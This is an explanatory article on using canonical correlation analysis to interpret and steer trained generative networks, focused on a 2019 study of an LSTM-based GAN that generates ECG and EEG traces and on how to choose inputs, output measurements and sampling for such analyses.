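# Canonical correlation analysis for explaining and steering a trained generative network

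## Generative networks, correlation and the idea of canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for relating two sets of measurements made on the same cases. It forms a weighted sum of each set, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced it in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936) and tried it on schoolchildren's test scores. Economists, meteorologists and brain researchers later adopted it, as Karakasis and Saad (2026) recount in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*.

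The method also works on a trained generative network, which turns a list of numbers into something like a heartbeat trace or an image. The first set holds the numbers that go in, and the second holds measurements of what comes out. The method estimates which inputs correlate with which features of the output. A user can then change the inputs to alter a chosen feature, which is called steering.

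### Generators and latent vectors

A generator is a trained network that maps an input to an output such as a signal, an image or a text. Its input is often a latent vector, a list of numbers usually drawn at random. The vector is called latent, or hidden, because its numbers don't appear in the training data. In the simplest generators, the same latent vector always gives the same output, and drawing a new vector gives a new output.

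Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a good example. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proposed training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes a random vector $z$ and produces a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes either a real example from the training data or a sample from the generator, and estimates the probability that its input is real.

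Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator so that real examples score higher and generated ones lower. The next step adjusts the generator so that its samples score higher. Both steps work on the same quantity, in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, first over real examples $x$ and then over latent vectors $z$. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. They proved that for networks of unlimited capacity, the best generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, at which point the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every input. Real networks only approximate this result. After training, the discriminator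 is no longer needed, and the generator can keep turning random numbers into plausible new data.

In the formula, $z$ occurs only inside $G(z)$, so the training score depends on the outputs taken together, not on which latent vector produced which output. *InfoGAN* (2016) notes that standard GAN training puts no restriction on how the generator uses its random input, so a single entry of $z$ need not match any meaningful feature.

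Suppose a trained generator takes inputs drawn independently from one distribution, and we swap the roles of input 1 and input 2. The new generator produces the same outputs with the same probabilities, so its training score is the same. The score therefore gives no reason for a feature to be controlled by input 1 rather than input 2. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, we can also rotate the whole latent space, so that every new input is a mixture of all the old ones, without changing the score.

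An input does not have to control just one feature. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) draws the GAN as a graph in which every latent variable influences every observed variable. A review of biomedical imaging, *Generative adversarial networks and adversarial methods in biomedical image analysis* (2018), warns that the latent dimensions may be "highly entangled". This is a nuisance in practice, because someone who wants a heartbeat trace with a particular character has to generate many traces and search through them by hand, as Harada, Hayashi and Uchida point out in *Biosignal Generation and Latent Variable Analysis with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019).

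The biomedical review also describes an experiment by Radford and colleagues on a GAN trained on faces. They took the latent point for a man with glasses, subtracted the point for a man without glasses and added the point for a woman without glasses. The result could be a picture of a woman with glasses. So a feature may correspond to a direction in latent space, meaning a particular combination of many inputs, even where no single input does.

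One response is to change the training, as *InfoGAN* does by giving the generator a second group of inputs and adding a term to the objective that keeps those inputs informative about the output. This does not help someone who already has a trained generator and wants to understand it. CCA needs only a collection of latent vectors and the outputs they produced, and it looks for weighted combinations of inputs.

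### Variance, covariance and correlation

CCA is based on correlation, which is easiest to understand with a small example. *Measures of Central Tendency, Dispersion and Association*, from a Penn State statistics course, uses four cases with two measurements each, $x$ and $y$. The mean of $x$ is 10 and the mean of $y$ is 5.

| $x$ | $y$ | $x$ minus its mean | $y$ minus its mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
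| 6 | 3 | −4 | −2 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Variance measures how widely one variable spreads. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by the number of cases minus one. For $x$ this gives (16 + 0 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 8, and for $y$ it gives 10 / 3, or about 3.33. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 2.83 for $x$ and 1.83 for $y$.

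Covariance measures whether two variables move together. The products in the last column add up to 14, so the covariance is 14 / 3, or about 4.67. A product is positive when both values lie above their means or both lie below. If high values of one variable went with low values of the other, the covariance would be negative.

Covariance depends on the units of measurement. If $x is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, the covariance grows tenfold, although the relation is the same. Correlation removes this dependence by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which here gives 4.67 / (2.83 × 1.83), or about 0.90. A correlation always lies between −1 and 1. At either extreme the points fall exactly on a straight line, and at 0 they have no straight-line trend. Two variables with a correlation of 0 can still have a curved relation, which matters for neural networks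 because many of the relations in them are curved.

### From 672 correlations to a few pairs

To correlate inputs with outputs, one first has to turn each output into numbers. An output measurement is a number computed from a generated output. For their heartbeat traces Harada and colleagues used seven:

- the maximum
- the time of the maximum
- the minimum
- the time of the minimum
- the length of the interval from maximum to minimum
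- the mean amplitude
- the mean frequency

The traces in one of their datasets were 96 time points long, and the generator received one random number per time point. Correlating each of these 96 inputs with each of the 7 measurements gives 672 correlations.

Such a table is easy to compute but hard for a person to interpret. Two teaching texts, Penn State's *Canonical Correlation Analysis* and *Deriving canonical correlation analysis*, motivate CCA by the number of pairs, which is the product of the sizes of the two sets and soon becomes too large for a person to inspect. The entries also overlap. A trace with a higher maximum will often have a higher mean amplitude, so one underlying relation can appear in several columns and be mistaken for several.

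A worse problem is that the table can hide a strong relation. Suppose one output measurement were the sum of all 96 inputs, each drawn independently with the same spread. The inputs would determine the measurement completely, and their sum would have a correlation of 1 with it, but each input alone would have a correlation of only 1/√96, or about 0.10. The table would show 96 faint entries in that column, and most readers would pass over them. Karakasis and Saad describe the same effect in sensor networks, where two groups of sensors can share a weak signal that no single pair of sensors reveals.

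Hotelling asked about whole sets of this kind. He pictured two marksmen standing side by side and firing at the same moment. The wind pushes both shots, and each misses by some distance sideways and some distance up or down. Hotelling wanted to relate one marksman's complete error, both numbers together, to the other's, whereas textbooks correlated only the sideways errors. He also had larger cases in mind, such as a battery of mental tests and a set of bodily measurements, and he asked how many independent relations connect two such sets and how strong each one is.

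His answer takes one line. Write $x$ for the list of inputs and $y$ for the list of output measurements, with $a$ and $b$ as two lists of weights:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ and } b \text{ to maximise } \operatorname{corr}(a^\top x,\; b^\top y)$$

Here $a^\top x$ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. After finding the best pair of sums, the method repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. There can be no more pairs than variables in the smaller set, so 96 inputs and 7 measurements give at most seven pairs.

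The terms that go with this are worth fixing now:

- A **canonical variate** is one of the weighted sums, either of the inputs or of the output measurements.
- A **canonical pair** is an input variate together with the output variate that CCA has matched to it.
- The **canonical correlation** is the correlation between the two variates of a pair.
- A **canonical weight** is the coefficient that a variable gets in its variate.
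- A **canonical loading** is the correlation between an original variable and the variate of its own set.

Each pair consists of one correlation and 103 weights, 96 for the inputs and 7 for the measurements. All seven pairs together have 721 weights, which is more numbers than the original table had, so CCA condenses the table only if a reader can ignore some of the pairs. The pairs are ordered from highest correlation to lowest. If the correlations fall off quickly, a reader can study the first one or two pairs and ignore the rest. If all seven stay high, CCA has separated the relations into uncorrelated parts but has not reduced their number.

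Hotelling's own example is small enough to show the whole thing at work, including the difference between a weight and a loading, which is easy to get wrong. The psychologist Truman Kelley had tested 140 seventh-grade children on reading speed, reading power, arithmetic speed and arithmetic power. Of the four correlations between a reading test and an arithmetic test, the highest was 0.24, between the two speeds. CCA did better. With every score in standard units, and with Hotelling's signs reversed on both sides (which leaves the correlation as it was), the first pair of variates is:

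- reading: 2.78 × speed − 2.27 × power
- arithmetic: 2.44 × speed − 1.00 × power

These two sums correlate at 0.39. Roughly, children who read fast for their level of reading power also tended to calculate fast for their level of arithmetic power. The second pair correlates at only 0.07. Hotelling judged this too small to distinguish from chance and concluded that the data gave evidence of only one common factor.

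Arithmetic power has a weight of −1.00, about two-fifths the size of the weight on arithmetic speed, but its loading, worked out from the correlations that Hotelling printed, is only 0.02, against 0.91 for arithmetic speed. The arithmetic variate is therefore almost entirely unrelated to how well a child scored on arithmetic power. The two arithmetic tests correlate with each other at 0.42, and the negative weight subtracts the part of arithmetic speed that goes along with arithmetic power. A variable's weight is used to build the sum and depends on which other variables are in the set, whereas its loading describes how the finished sum relates to that variable. Loadings are therefore usually a better place to start when interpreting a variate.

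Another convenient property of canonical correlations, which Hotelling put at the centre of his paper, is that they don't depend on how one expresses each set. If one replaces the maximum and minimum of a heartbeat trace with the maximum and the difference between the two, the weights change but every canonical correlation stays the same, because the new numbers are weighted sums of the old ones. Adding a measurement that carries new information can change the correlations, so the choice of measurements still matters a great deal.

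Researchers apply CCA to neural networks for two purposes. Some use methods such as SVCCA to score how similar two layers or two networks are by comparing their internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Others use CCA to relate a network's inputs to measurements of its outputs, as Harada and colleagues did with their heartbeat generator.

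## The 2019 study that explained and controlled a heartbeat generator with CCA

The heartbeat study grew out of a shortage of data. Heart and brain recordings vary a lot from person to person, and researchers often have few of them, so a network trained to classify them tends to learn the quirks of its training examples. Hayashi's 2021 report to a Japanese research funder, *Probabilistic model-based time-series forecasting neural networks and related applications to biosignal forecasting*, describes this problem as the background to the project. In 2018, Harada, Hayashi and Uchida trained GANs to produce artificial recordings, which they added to the real ones to train better classifiers.

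The 2018 system needed a separate GAN for each class of recording, such as those from healthy and diseased hearts. It also did not explain how the random input related to the output trace. The 2019 paper addressed both problems. It appeared as a preprint in May and in *IEEE Access* later that year.

### One random number per time step

The new generator consists mainly of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, a kind of recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal memory from each step to the next. At every step, the generator receives a class label, which stays the same for the whole trace, and a new random number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These random numbers together make up the latent vector. Four LSTM layers of 400 units each process both inputs, and a final layer maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, the range to which the researchers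 had also scaled the real recordings.

The label makes this a conditional GAN, so a user can choose the class of the output. The discriminator is also an LSTM network. It receives the label along with each trace, so it should reject a realistic heartbeat of the wrong class.

Harada and colleagues also used a training rule called unrolling to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. Unrolling trains the discriminator several steps ahead, updates the generator against that more advanced version, and then returns the discriminator to an earlier state. Mode collapse would also spoil a CCA, because the outputs would hardly vary and the inputs would have nothing to correlate with.

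The team trained the system on three public datasets. Two contain electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and the third contains electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's.

| Dataset | Time points per trace | Classes | Traces used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 96 | 133 normal heartbeats, 67 with myocardial infarction | 160 |
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | 581 heartbeats from each of two leads | 996 |
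| Epileptic Seizure Recognition (EEG) | 178 | 9,200 normal traces, 2,300 recorded during seizures | 9,200 |

A lead records the heart's electrical activity from one angle, so the two classes of TwoLeadECG differ in which lead recorded the signal, not in the patient's health.

To check whether the generated traces looked real, the researchers measured their distance from real recordings after stretching and compressing the time axis to line up each pair. The baseline was the average distance among the real recordings. A much larger distance would mean the generated traces were poor imitations, while a much smaller one would suggest they were copies. The distance was close to the baseline, and the traces were about as good as those from earlier GANs that handled one class at a time.

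They then tested the label by moving it from class 1 to class 2 in 100 small steps while holding the random numbers fixed. On ECG200, the swing at the start of the heartbeat became gentler and the middle of the trace flattened. On the EEG data, the frequency rose. This kind of control came from training the generator with class labels. The generator had never received labels for peak height or mean frequency, so the researchers used CCA for those.

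### The loadings of the first pair

The analysis paired latent vectors with measurements of the traces they produced. For the two ECG datasets, these were the seven measurements listed earlier. For the EEG data, they were the mean amplitude, the standard deviation, the median and the mean frequency, which allows at most four canonical pairs. Harada and colleagues plotted the loadings of the first pair separately for each class.

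On ECG200, in both classes, the first pair linked the first four of the noise's 96 time steps with the maximum and the mean frequency of the trace. For the other two datasets, the researchers plotted the loadings but did not single out any time steps or measurements in the text.

They did not explain why the first four steps should matter so much, but the architecture is a plausible reason. An ordinary forward LSTM carries information only from earlier steps to later ones, so a random number that enters at step 1 can affect all 96 points of the trace, while one that enters at step 90 can affect only the last seven. The ECG200 heartbeats also have a peak close to the start. If that peak is the maximum of the trace, the 50th random number enters too late to change its height.

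The loadings don't measure how strongly the inputs and measurements are linked, since each loading involves only its own side. The first pair's contribution to the correlation between one input and one measurement is the product of the input's loading, the canonical correlation and the measurement's loading. Suppose an early time step has a loading of 0.5 and the maximum has a loading of 0.8. The contribution is 0.36 if the canonical correlation is 0.9 but only 0.12 if it is 0.3, even though the plots of the loadings would look the same in both cases.

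The preprint's text describes the relation on ECG200 as strong but gives no canonical correlation values. It also doesn't give the number of generated traces analyzed, which matters because CCA with 96 inputs can find high correlations by chance. With 97 traces or fewer, CCA would give a perfect correlation even if the inputs were unrelated to the outputs. The text doesn't mention a held-out correlation, which is the correlation of the same two variates on fresh samples. This check would have been easy because a generator can produce as many fresh samples as needed.

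The loadings describe a single trained generator, and the preprint mentions no second training run. Given the architecture, the early steps may well be important in another run too, but the signs of the loadings could differ. Flipping the sign of every random number leaves their distribution unchanged, so an equally good generator could produce high peaks from low early numbers instead of high ones.

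### The control test

To steer the generator, the researchers multiplied the input loadings of the first pair by a constant between 0 and 2 and fed the result to the generator as its latent vector. For example, if the first time step had a loading of 0.5, the first entry of the latent vector would go from 0 to 1 as the constant rose from 0 to 2.

On ECG200, the maximum and the mean frequency rose in both classes as the constant increased. For TwoLeadECG and the EEG data, Harada and colleagues report that the characteristics of the traces changed in line with the loadings, but they do not say which characteristics changed or by how much.

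This was an advance on searching through traces by hand. The researchers used the loadings to predict which measurements would rise, changed the input accordingly, and found that those measurements did rise. They did this without retraining the network or using labels for either feature. The researchers believed theirs was the first study to control a GAN's output by analysing the data it generated.

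The test was limited, though, because the researchers tried only the first canonical pair. The maximum and the mean frequency rose together, as expected of two measurements in the same variate. Raising the peak without changing the frequency would require a different direction, perhaps one that combines several canonical pairs.

The constants also cover only one side of zero. If the relation is roughly linear, negative constants should lower both measurements. But the published result could also arise if an input of all zeros gives an unusually flat trace, which becomes less flat as the input moves away from zero in any direction. The maximum would then rise with positive constants, with negative ones, and along a random direction. Testing negative constants or a comparison direction of the same length could distinguish the two explanations, but the preprint reports neither test.

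More recent steering research has included such comparisons. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) deals with diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers identified internal components connected with an attribute, such as the colour of a door, and steered the top eight. For comparison, they also steered eight components connected with a different attribute and eight chosen at random. They judged 200 images per attempted change. Steering the top eight turned a red door blue. Steering the random components left the images almost unchanged, and steering those for the other attribute turned the door white. Results like these rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the network would have had the same effect.

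Some steering studies now also find a direction on one set of data and test it on another. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, fitted each steering direction on images from 700 random seeds and evaluated it on the remaining seeds.

### The size of the test inputs

A short calculation shows that the control test's inputs were also much too small to resemble the random vectors used to train the generator.

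The length of a latent vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3. A vector of 96 such numbers therefore has an average squared length of 96/3 = 32, and a typical length of √32, or about 5.7.

Random vectors stay close to this value. The square of one uniform number has a variance of 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, and the variances of independent numbers add up. The squared length then has a standard deviation of

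$$\sqrt{96 \times \tfrac{4}{45}} \approx 2.9$$

so nearly all random inputs have a squared length somewhere between 23 and 41.

The steered inputs are far outside this range. For independent inputs the squared loadings add up to 1, because each one is the share of the variate's variance that comes from that input. The list of loadings therefore has a length of about 1. Multiplying it by a constant between 0 and 2 gives an input of length 2 at most, with a squared length of 4, which is almost ten standard deviations below the average. The same calculation for the other two datasets gives similar results:

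| Dataset | Random numbers per trace | Typical length of a random input | Greatest length of a steered input | Gap in squared length, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | 5.2 | about 2 | 8.6 |
| ECG200 | 96 | 5.7 | about 2 | 9.6 |
| EEG | 178 | 7.7 | about 2 | 13.9 |

For ECG200, the chance of drawing a random input of length 2 or less is below one in 10³⁷. Training ran for 10,000 passes through 160 heartbeats, which would require millions of random inputs, so it almost certainly never included an input this short.

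The calculation assumes that the CCA used many samples. With few samples, chance correlations among the inputs can lengthen the vector of loadings. But even with only 200 samples, its length would be at most about 1.7. Doubling the vector would then give a squared length of 11.5, still seven standard deviations below the average.

Suppose the first four loadings were 0.5 each and the other 92 were zero, a simplified version of what the researchers described. At the top of the range, the latent vector would be four ones followed by 92 zeros. The ones are the largest values the network could have received in training, but the zeros are unusual, because in training every step had its own random number, typically about 0.6 away from zero.

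For a random latent vector, the variate, which is the sum weighted by these loadings, has a standard deviation of about 0.58. At a constant of 2, the steered input gives a sum of 2, about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. The researchers therefore tested an extreme value of one combination of inputs while holding everything else at or near zero.

The generator still responded to these odd inputs as the loadings predicted, and a network with smooth responses may behave much the same nearer to its usual inputs. But the test followed only one line from one starting point, the vector of zeros. A user who wants a taller peak will normally start from a heartbeat generated from 96 ordinary random numbers, and the effect of adding the direction there could be smaller or vary between heartbeats. One could test this by adding the direction to many random latent vectors and measuring the average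 change.

### The limits that the researchers named

Harada and colleagues acknowledged that linear CCA has limits and said they used it to get a broad estimate of the generator's behaviour. They ended the paper by listing five limitations, two of which directly concern steering.

The method cannot control a characteristic that hardly varies in the training data. If every training heartbeat has its peak at the same moment, a good generator will put the peak there too, and no combination of inputs will correlate with its timing. Any other method of finding a direction has the same limit, because a user can steer only within the variety that the generator has learned.

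The generator may also fail to reproduce fast oscillations, because an LSTM tends to smooth its output. This could limit how far anyone can raise the mean frequency, one of the two measurements that the ECG200 test increased.

The remaining three concern training. The GAN's loss doesn't indicate when to stop, the quality of the traces depends on settings that someone has to tune, and training takes a long time. The first also affects CCA, because two people who stop training at different points will analyse different generators.

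### Later work

Nobody seems to have repeated or extended this analysis, on GANs or on diffusion models. It also received little further publicity. A Japanese poster by Hayashi, *ヒトが発する電気を解き明かす* ("Unravelling the electricity that humans emit"), cites the study and mentions the analysis of latent variables in one line. It shows EEG traces generated at 2, 10 and 30 hertz but doesn't explain how the frequency was set. In the 2021 report to the funder, Hayashi presented the work as a way of producing extra training data that improved the classification of ECGs and EEGs. The report doesn't mention CCA, and its list of publications includes no follow-up study.

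The work closest to the 2019 study is *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis for Controllable Concept Manipulation* (2020), which also starts with a trained GAN. A separate, pretrained classifier scores a generated image and variations of it, and the researchers use the scores to rank the latent dimensions by how closely they relate to a given class. They noted that most concepts relate to more than one dimension. CCA handles this by giving every dimension a weight, whereas with a ranking the user has to work out how to combine the top few.

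*GANSpace* (2020) instead finds directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions in which a single set of numbers varies most. This method uses no output measurements, so a person has to look at what each direction does to the image and name it.

PCA has also been the more popular choice for diffusion models. *ELROND* (2026) collects 10,000 gradients for each concept, applies PCA or a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks data down into a few active parts) to them, and adds the resulting directions to the numbers that represent a word in the prompt. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) steers with the difference between two PCA-based approximations of the model, one for a single class of images and one for all images.

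Some researchers have built control into time-series generators from the start. *Unsupervised and Interpretable Synthesizing for Electrical Time Series Based on Information Maximizing Generative Adversarial Nets* (2024) applies the InfoGAN approach to solar panel output, with one extra input between −2 and 2. After training, that input tracked the magnitude and volatility of the generated power curves. This gives the user a ready-made control, but the training process determines which features it changes.

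According to the review *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine*, many early studies generated short signals from a single lead, as the 2019 generator did, but researchers now also need 12-lead recordings in which the different views of the heart are consistent with one another. A 12-lead generator would have many more outputs to measure, and anyone applying CCA to it would have to choose which to include.

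## Choosing the inputs, the output measurements and how to sample them

CCA works on a table with one row per generated output. Some columns hold the inputs and the rest hold the output measurements. The analyst first has to choose which inputs and measurements to include and how to produce the rows. These choices matter because software will return canonical pairs for almost any table, including one that cannot answer the analyst's question.

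### Noise, intermediate vectors, labels and prompts

The raw noise is the simplest choice of input, and Harada and colleagues used it for their heartbeat generator. The analyst knows exactly how the noise is distributed, but a feature of the output may depend on it in a nonlinear way that no weighted sum captures well.

Some generators first turn the noise into a second vector. StyleGAN, an image generator introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), uses a mapping network to turn its noise vector $z$ into a vector $w$, then builds the image from $w$. The distribution of $w$ isn't fixed in advance, so training can shape it, and the paper argues that this lets features line up better with straight directions. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) looked for boundaries between faces with and without an attribute, and found much better separation with $w$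 than with $z$. CCA is linear, so it will probably find stronger correlations with $w$ too.

The entries of $w$ are not independent. In *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020) examined a million of these vectors from StyleGAN2 and found that the entries had heavily skewed distributions. Undoing the last step of the mapping network removed most of the skew, but the entries still depended on one another. The researchers then whitened the vectors, rotating and rescaling them so that the entries were uncorrelated and had equal spread. Like any such re-expression of a set, whitening leaves the canonical correlations unchanged.

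A class label can enter the table as a column of zeros and ones. A label with more than two classes needs one such column for every class except one, because a full set would add up to 1 in each row, making the last column redundant. The heartbeat generator's label stays the same at every time step, so it needs only one column in total.

The alternative is to analyze each class separately, as in the heartbeat study. A joint analysis with a label column lets the class shift a measurement up or down, but gives each noise input a single weight for all classes. Suppose a high value of the first noise input raises the peak of a healthy heartbeat and lowers the peak of a diseased one. The two effects would partly or wholly cancel in a joint analysis, while separate analyses would show both. Separate analyses need more samples in total, but a generator can easily produce them, so separate analyses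 are usually better unless the aim is to measure the effect of the label itself.

For a language model, the analyst has to code features of the prompt as numbers. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) coded prompt length as +1 for long and −1 for short in an experiment on a DeepSeek model. The experiment was mainly about the roles that the prompts assigned to the model, but it included length as a separate factor because length can also affect the quality of an answer. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve language models to choose among five invented hotels, and coded features such as guest rating, price and eco-certification as columns of zeros and ones. Neither study used CCA, but both built the kind of input table that it requires.

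Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many answers. The DeepSeek experiment collected eight per prompt. This randomness acts like an unrecorded input. It weakens the correlations, but it doesn't bias them towards any prompt feature because it is independent of them all. Averaging each measurement over several answers to the same prompt reduces this effect.

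### What to measure in the output

CCA can relate the inputs only to properties of the output that someone has measured. If the noise controls the depth of a notch in the middle of a heartbeat, but none of the measurements depends on that depth, no canonical pair will show the relation. Adding measurements can reveal more relations, but some kinds of measurement cause problems.

One of the seven ECG measurements may be redundant. If the minimum always comes after the maximum, the length of the interval between them is the difference of their times. In that case there can be at most six canonical pairs, and the usual formulas fail because infinitely many sets of weights give the same variate.

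Near-duplicates are harder to notice because the computation still runs. If two measurements in standard units correlate at 0.99, their difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. CCA can build a variate from this difference, but scaling it up to a standard deviation of 1 requires weights of about +7.1 and −7.1. The loadings of the two measurements would be only about 0.07 and −0.07. A reader who saw only the weights would think both measurements were extremely important, when the variate measures only the small difference between them. That difference may be a real feature or rounding error. Unless there is a reason to care about it, dropping one of the two measurements is safer.

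A measurement that never changes also has to be removed, because calculating a correlation would mean dividing by its standard deviation, which is zero. Slycat, a program that analyses batches of simulation runs, rejects such columns, according to its documentation page *Canonical Correlation Analysis Model*. It also deletes any row with a missing or infinite value in a column under analysis, which can bias the result, as explained below.

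Measurements that jump are easier to overlook. A trace might have a peak of 0.80 at step 10 and another of 0.79 at step 60. If a tiny change in the noise raises the second peak to 0.81, the time of the maximum jumps from step 10 to step 60, although the trace looks almost the same. The height of the maximum rises by only 0.01.

When a generator's outputs have two peaks, the time of the maximum mostly depends on which peak is taller. Suppose neither peak ever moves, and one weighted sum of the inputs determines the difference in their heights. If that difference follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the sum will correlate with the time of the maximum at √(2/π), or about 0.80. An analyst could easily conclude that changing this sum shifts a peak in time, then find while steering that the maximum stays at the same step until the other peak becomes taller. It is better to measure the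 height and position of each peak within its own window, such as steps 1 to 30 and steps 45 to 75. A histogram of each measurement is an easy way to find this problem, since two separate clumps usually mean that the measurement jumps between two ranges of values.

All the measurements so far are formulas, so anyone can check what they mean. But there is no simple formula for whether a face looks young or a picture shows a sandal. To measure such things, researchers use the scores of a second network, a classifier, as output measurements. Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, did this for images of clothing when they ranked the latent dimensions. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of Generative Adversarial Networks using Supervised Learning*, drew 3,000 random latent vectors, scored the resulting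 faces on 40 attributes and fitted a linear map from the vectors to the scores.

With scores, overlap is a problem again. In the face study, the directions for "young" and "attractive" had a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers moved one man's picture towards "young", its "male" score fell from 0.9996 to 0.0002, and the man gained lipstick and heavy makeup. They then refitted the map with a penalty on similar directions. With the penalty, the "male" score was still 0.997 after the move, and the "young" score rose from 0.61 to 0.90, compared with 0.99 without the penalty.

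Such an overlap may arise because the generator links youth with femininity, or because the classifier has learned to treat makeup as a sign of youth. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone, so someone has to look at the pictures. A formula such as the mean amplitude avoids classifier errors of this kind and is preferable wherever one exists.

Classifier scores also need preparation. If the scores for ten classes sum to 1, as Li and colleagues' did, one of the ten columns is redundant. Scores near 0 or 1 are also squeezed together, which curves relations that might otherwise be linear. For a yes-or-no attribute with score $p$, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ spreads these scores out, so that a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 counts about as much as one from 0.90 to 0.99.

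### Random draws as an experiment

If the analyst draws each latent number independently with a random number generator, a correlation between one of them and the output reflects either a causal effect or chance. Correlation does not imply causation when something else might explain why two quantities move together, but random draws rule that out, as assigning treatments by lottery does in a medical trial.

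Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a formal version of this argument. For a randomised input $X_j$ and an output $Y$, they show that

$$P(Y \mid X_j = x) = P(Y \mid \operatorname{do}(X_j = x))$$

The left side is the distribution of the output among samples where the input happened to equal $x$. The right side, with the "do", is the distribution that would result from setting the input to $x$. Since the two are equal, a randomised input is associated with the output exactly when changing the input changes the output's distribution. This holds only for values of $x$ that the random draw could have produced, so draws between −1 and 1 provide no evidence about an input of 3.

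This effect is an average over the other inputs. Social scientists estimate the same kind of quantity in surveys where people choose between profiles with random attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the joint distribution of the other attributes. Baig and colleagues found that raising a hotel's guest rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased its chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points on average. They also randomised the order of the list and found that being listed first had the same effect as a price cut of about $12 a night.

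Averaging over the other inputs can completely hide an input's effect. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two coin flips and an output that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Each flip alone is unrelated to the output, but turning over either coin always changes the result. A correlation between a randomised input and the output is evidence of an effect, but a lack of correlation doesn't rule out an effect.

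CCA correlates weighted sums of inputs, so the argument must also hold for sums. It holds exactly if the inputs are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Any direction in the latent space can then be treated as a single input, because the position along it is independent of the position along every perpendicular direction. With uniform inputs, like those of the heartbeat generator, positions along perpendicular directions are uncorrelated but not fully independent, so the argument holds only approximately for a sum. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues rely on independence in a similar way in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*. They prove that a general measure of association between their latent factors and a classifier's output equals a measure of causal influence, and caution that this depends on how they set up the model.

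Deleting rows can undo the randomisation. Suppose two inputs are independent and normal, and the traces have no clear peak whenever the sum of the two is negative. If the software drops those rows, the two inputs correlate at about −0.47 in the remaining data, and an input that has no effect on a measurement can correlate with it through the other input. Baig and colleagues faced the same risk with answers that their program could not read. They planned to test whether such failures depended on the hotels' attributes, and to report worst-case bounds for any model that failed more than 5% of the time. For a generator, the simplest solution is to choose measurements that exist for every output.

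### When the inputs come from real data

The argument fails if the analyst collects inputs instead of drawing them. For example, a network with two inputs might output only the first, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlate at 0.9 in the collected data, the second input also correlates at 0.9 with the output, although the network doesn't use it. The correlation disappears if the analyst draws both inputs independently.

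| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output, collected inputs | 1 | 0.9 |
| Correlation with the output, independent draws | 1 | 0 |
| Canonical weight (standard units), either way | 1 | 0 |

With a single output, the correlations in the table are also the canonical loadings. For collected inputs, the loadings are therefore misleading and the weights are correct, an important exception to the usual advice to start with the loadings. But the weights are not always reliable either. If $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$, the data could not determine how to divide the weight between them. If the analyst had left $x_1$ out of the table, all the weight would fall on $x_2$.

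Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same function with two binary inputs that are always equal. They show that Shapley values, a well-known way of dividing credit among inputs, give $x_2$ some credit if one averages over the values of $x_1$ that occur with each $x_2$ in the data, but none if one sets $x_2$ and draws $x_1$ independently. They stress that this concerns only the program, whose inputs are causes of its output however the features are related in the outside world.

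Prompts from real users have this problem. People who write long prompts may also write more precise ones, so length would correlate with the quality of the answers even if the model responded only to precision. Baig and colleagues make the same point about hotel recommendations scraped from the web, where a hotel's rating is confounded with its actual quality and popularity.

### Inputs that never occur in use

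The literature on explaining predictions contains a well-known criticism of independent draws. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that shuffling one feature of a dataset independently of the others creates impossible cases, such as pregnant men in data that record sex and pregnancy. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of retired children. Such cases are absent from a model's training data, so its response to them may be arbitrary.

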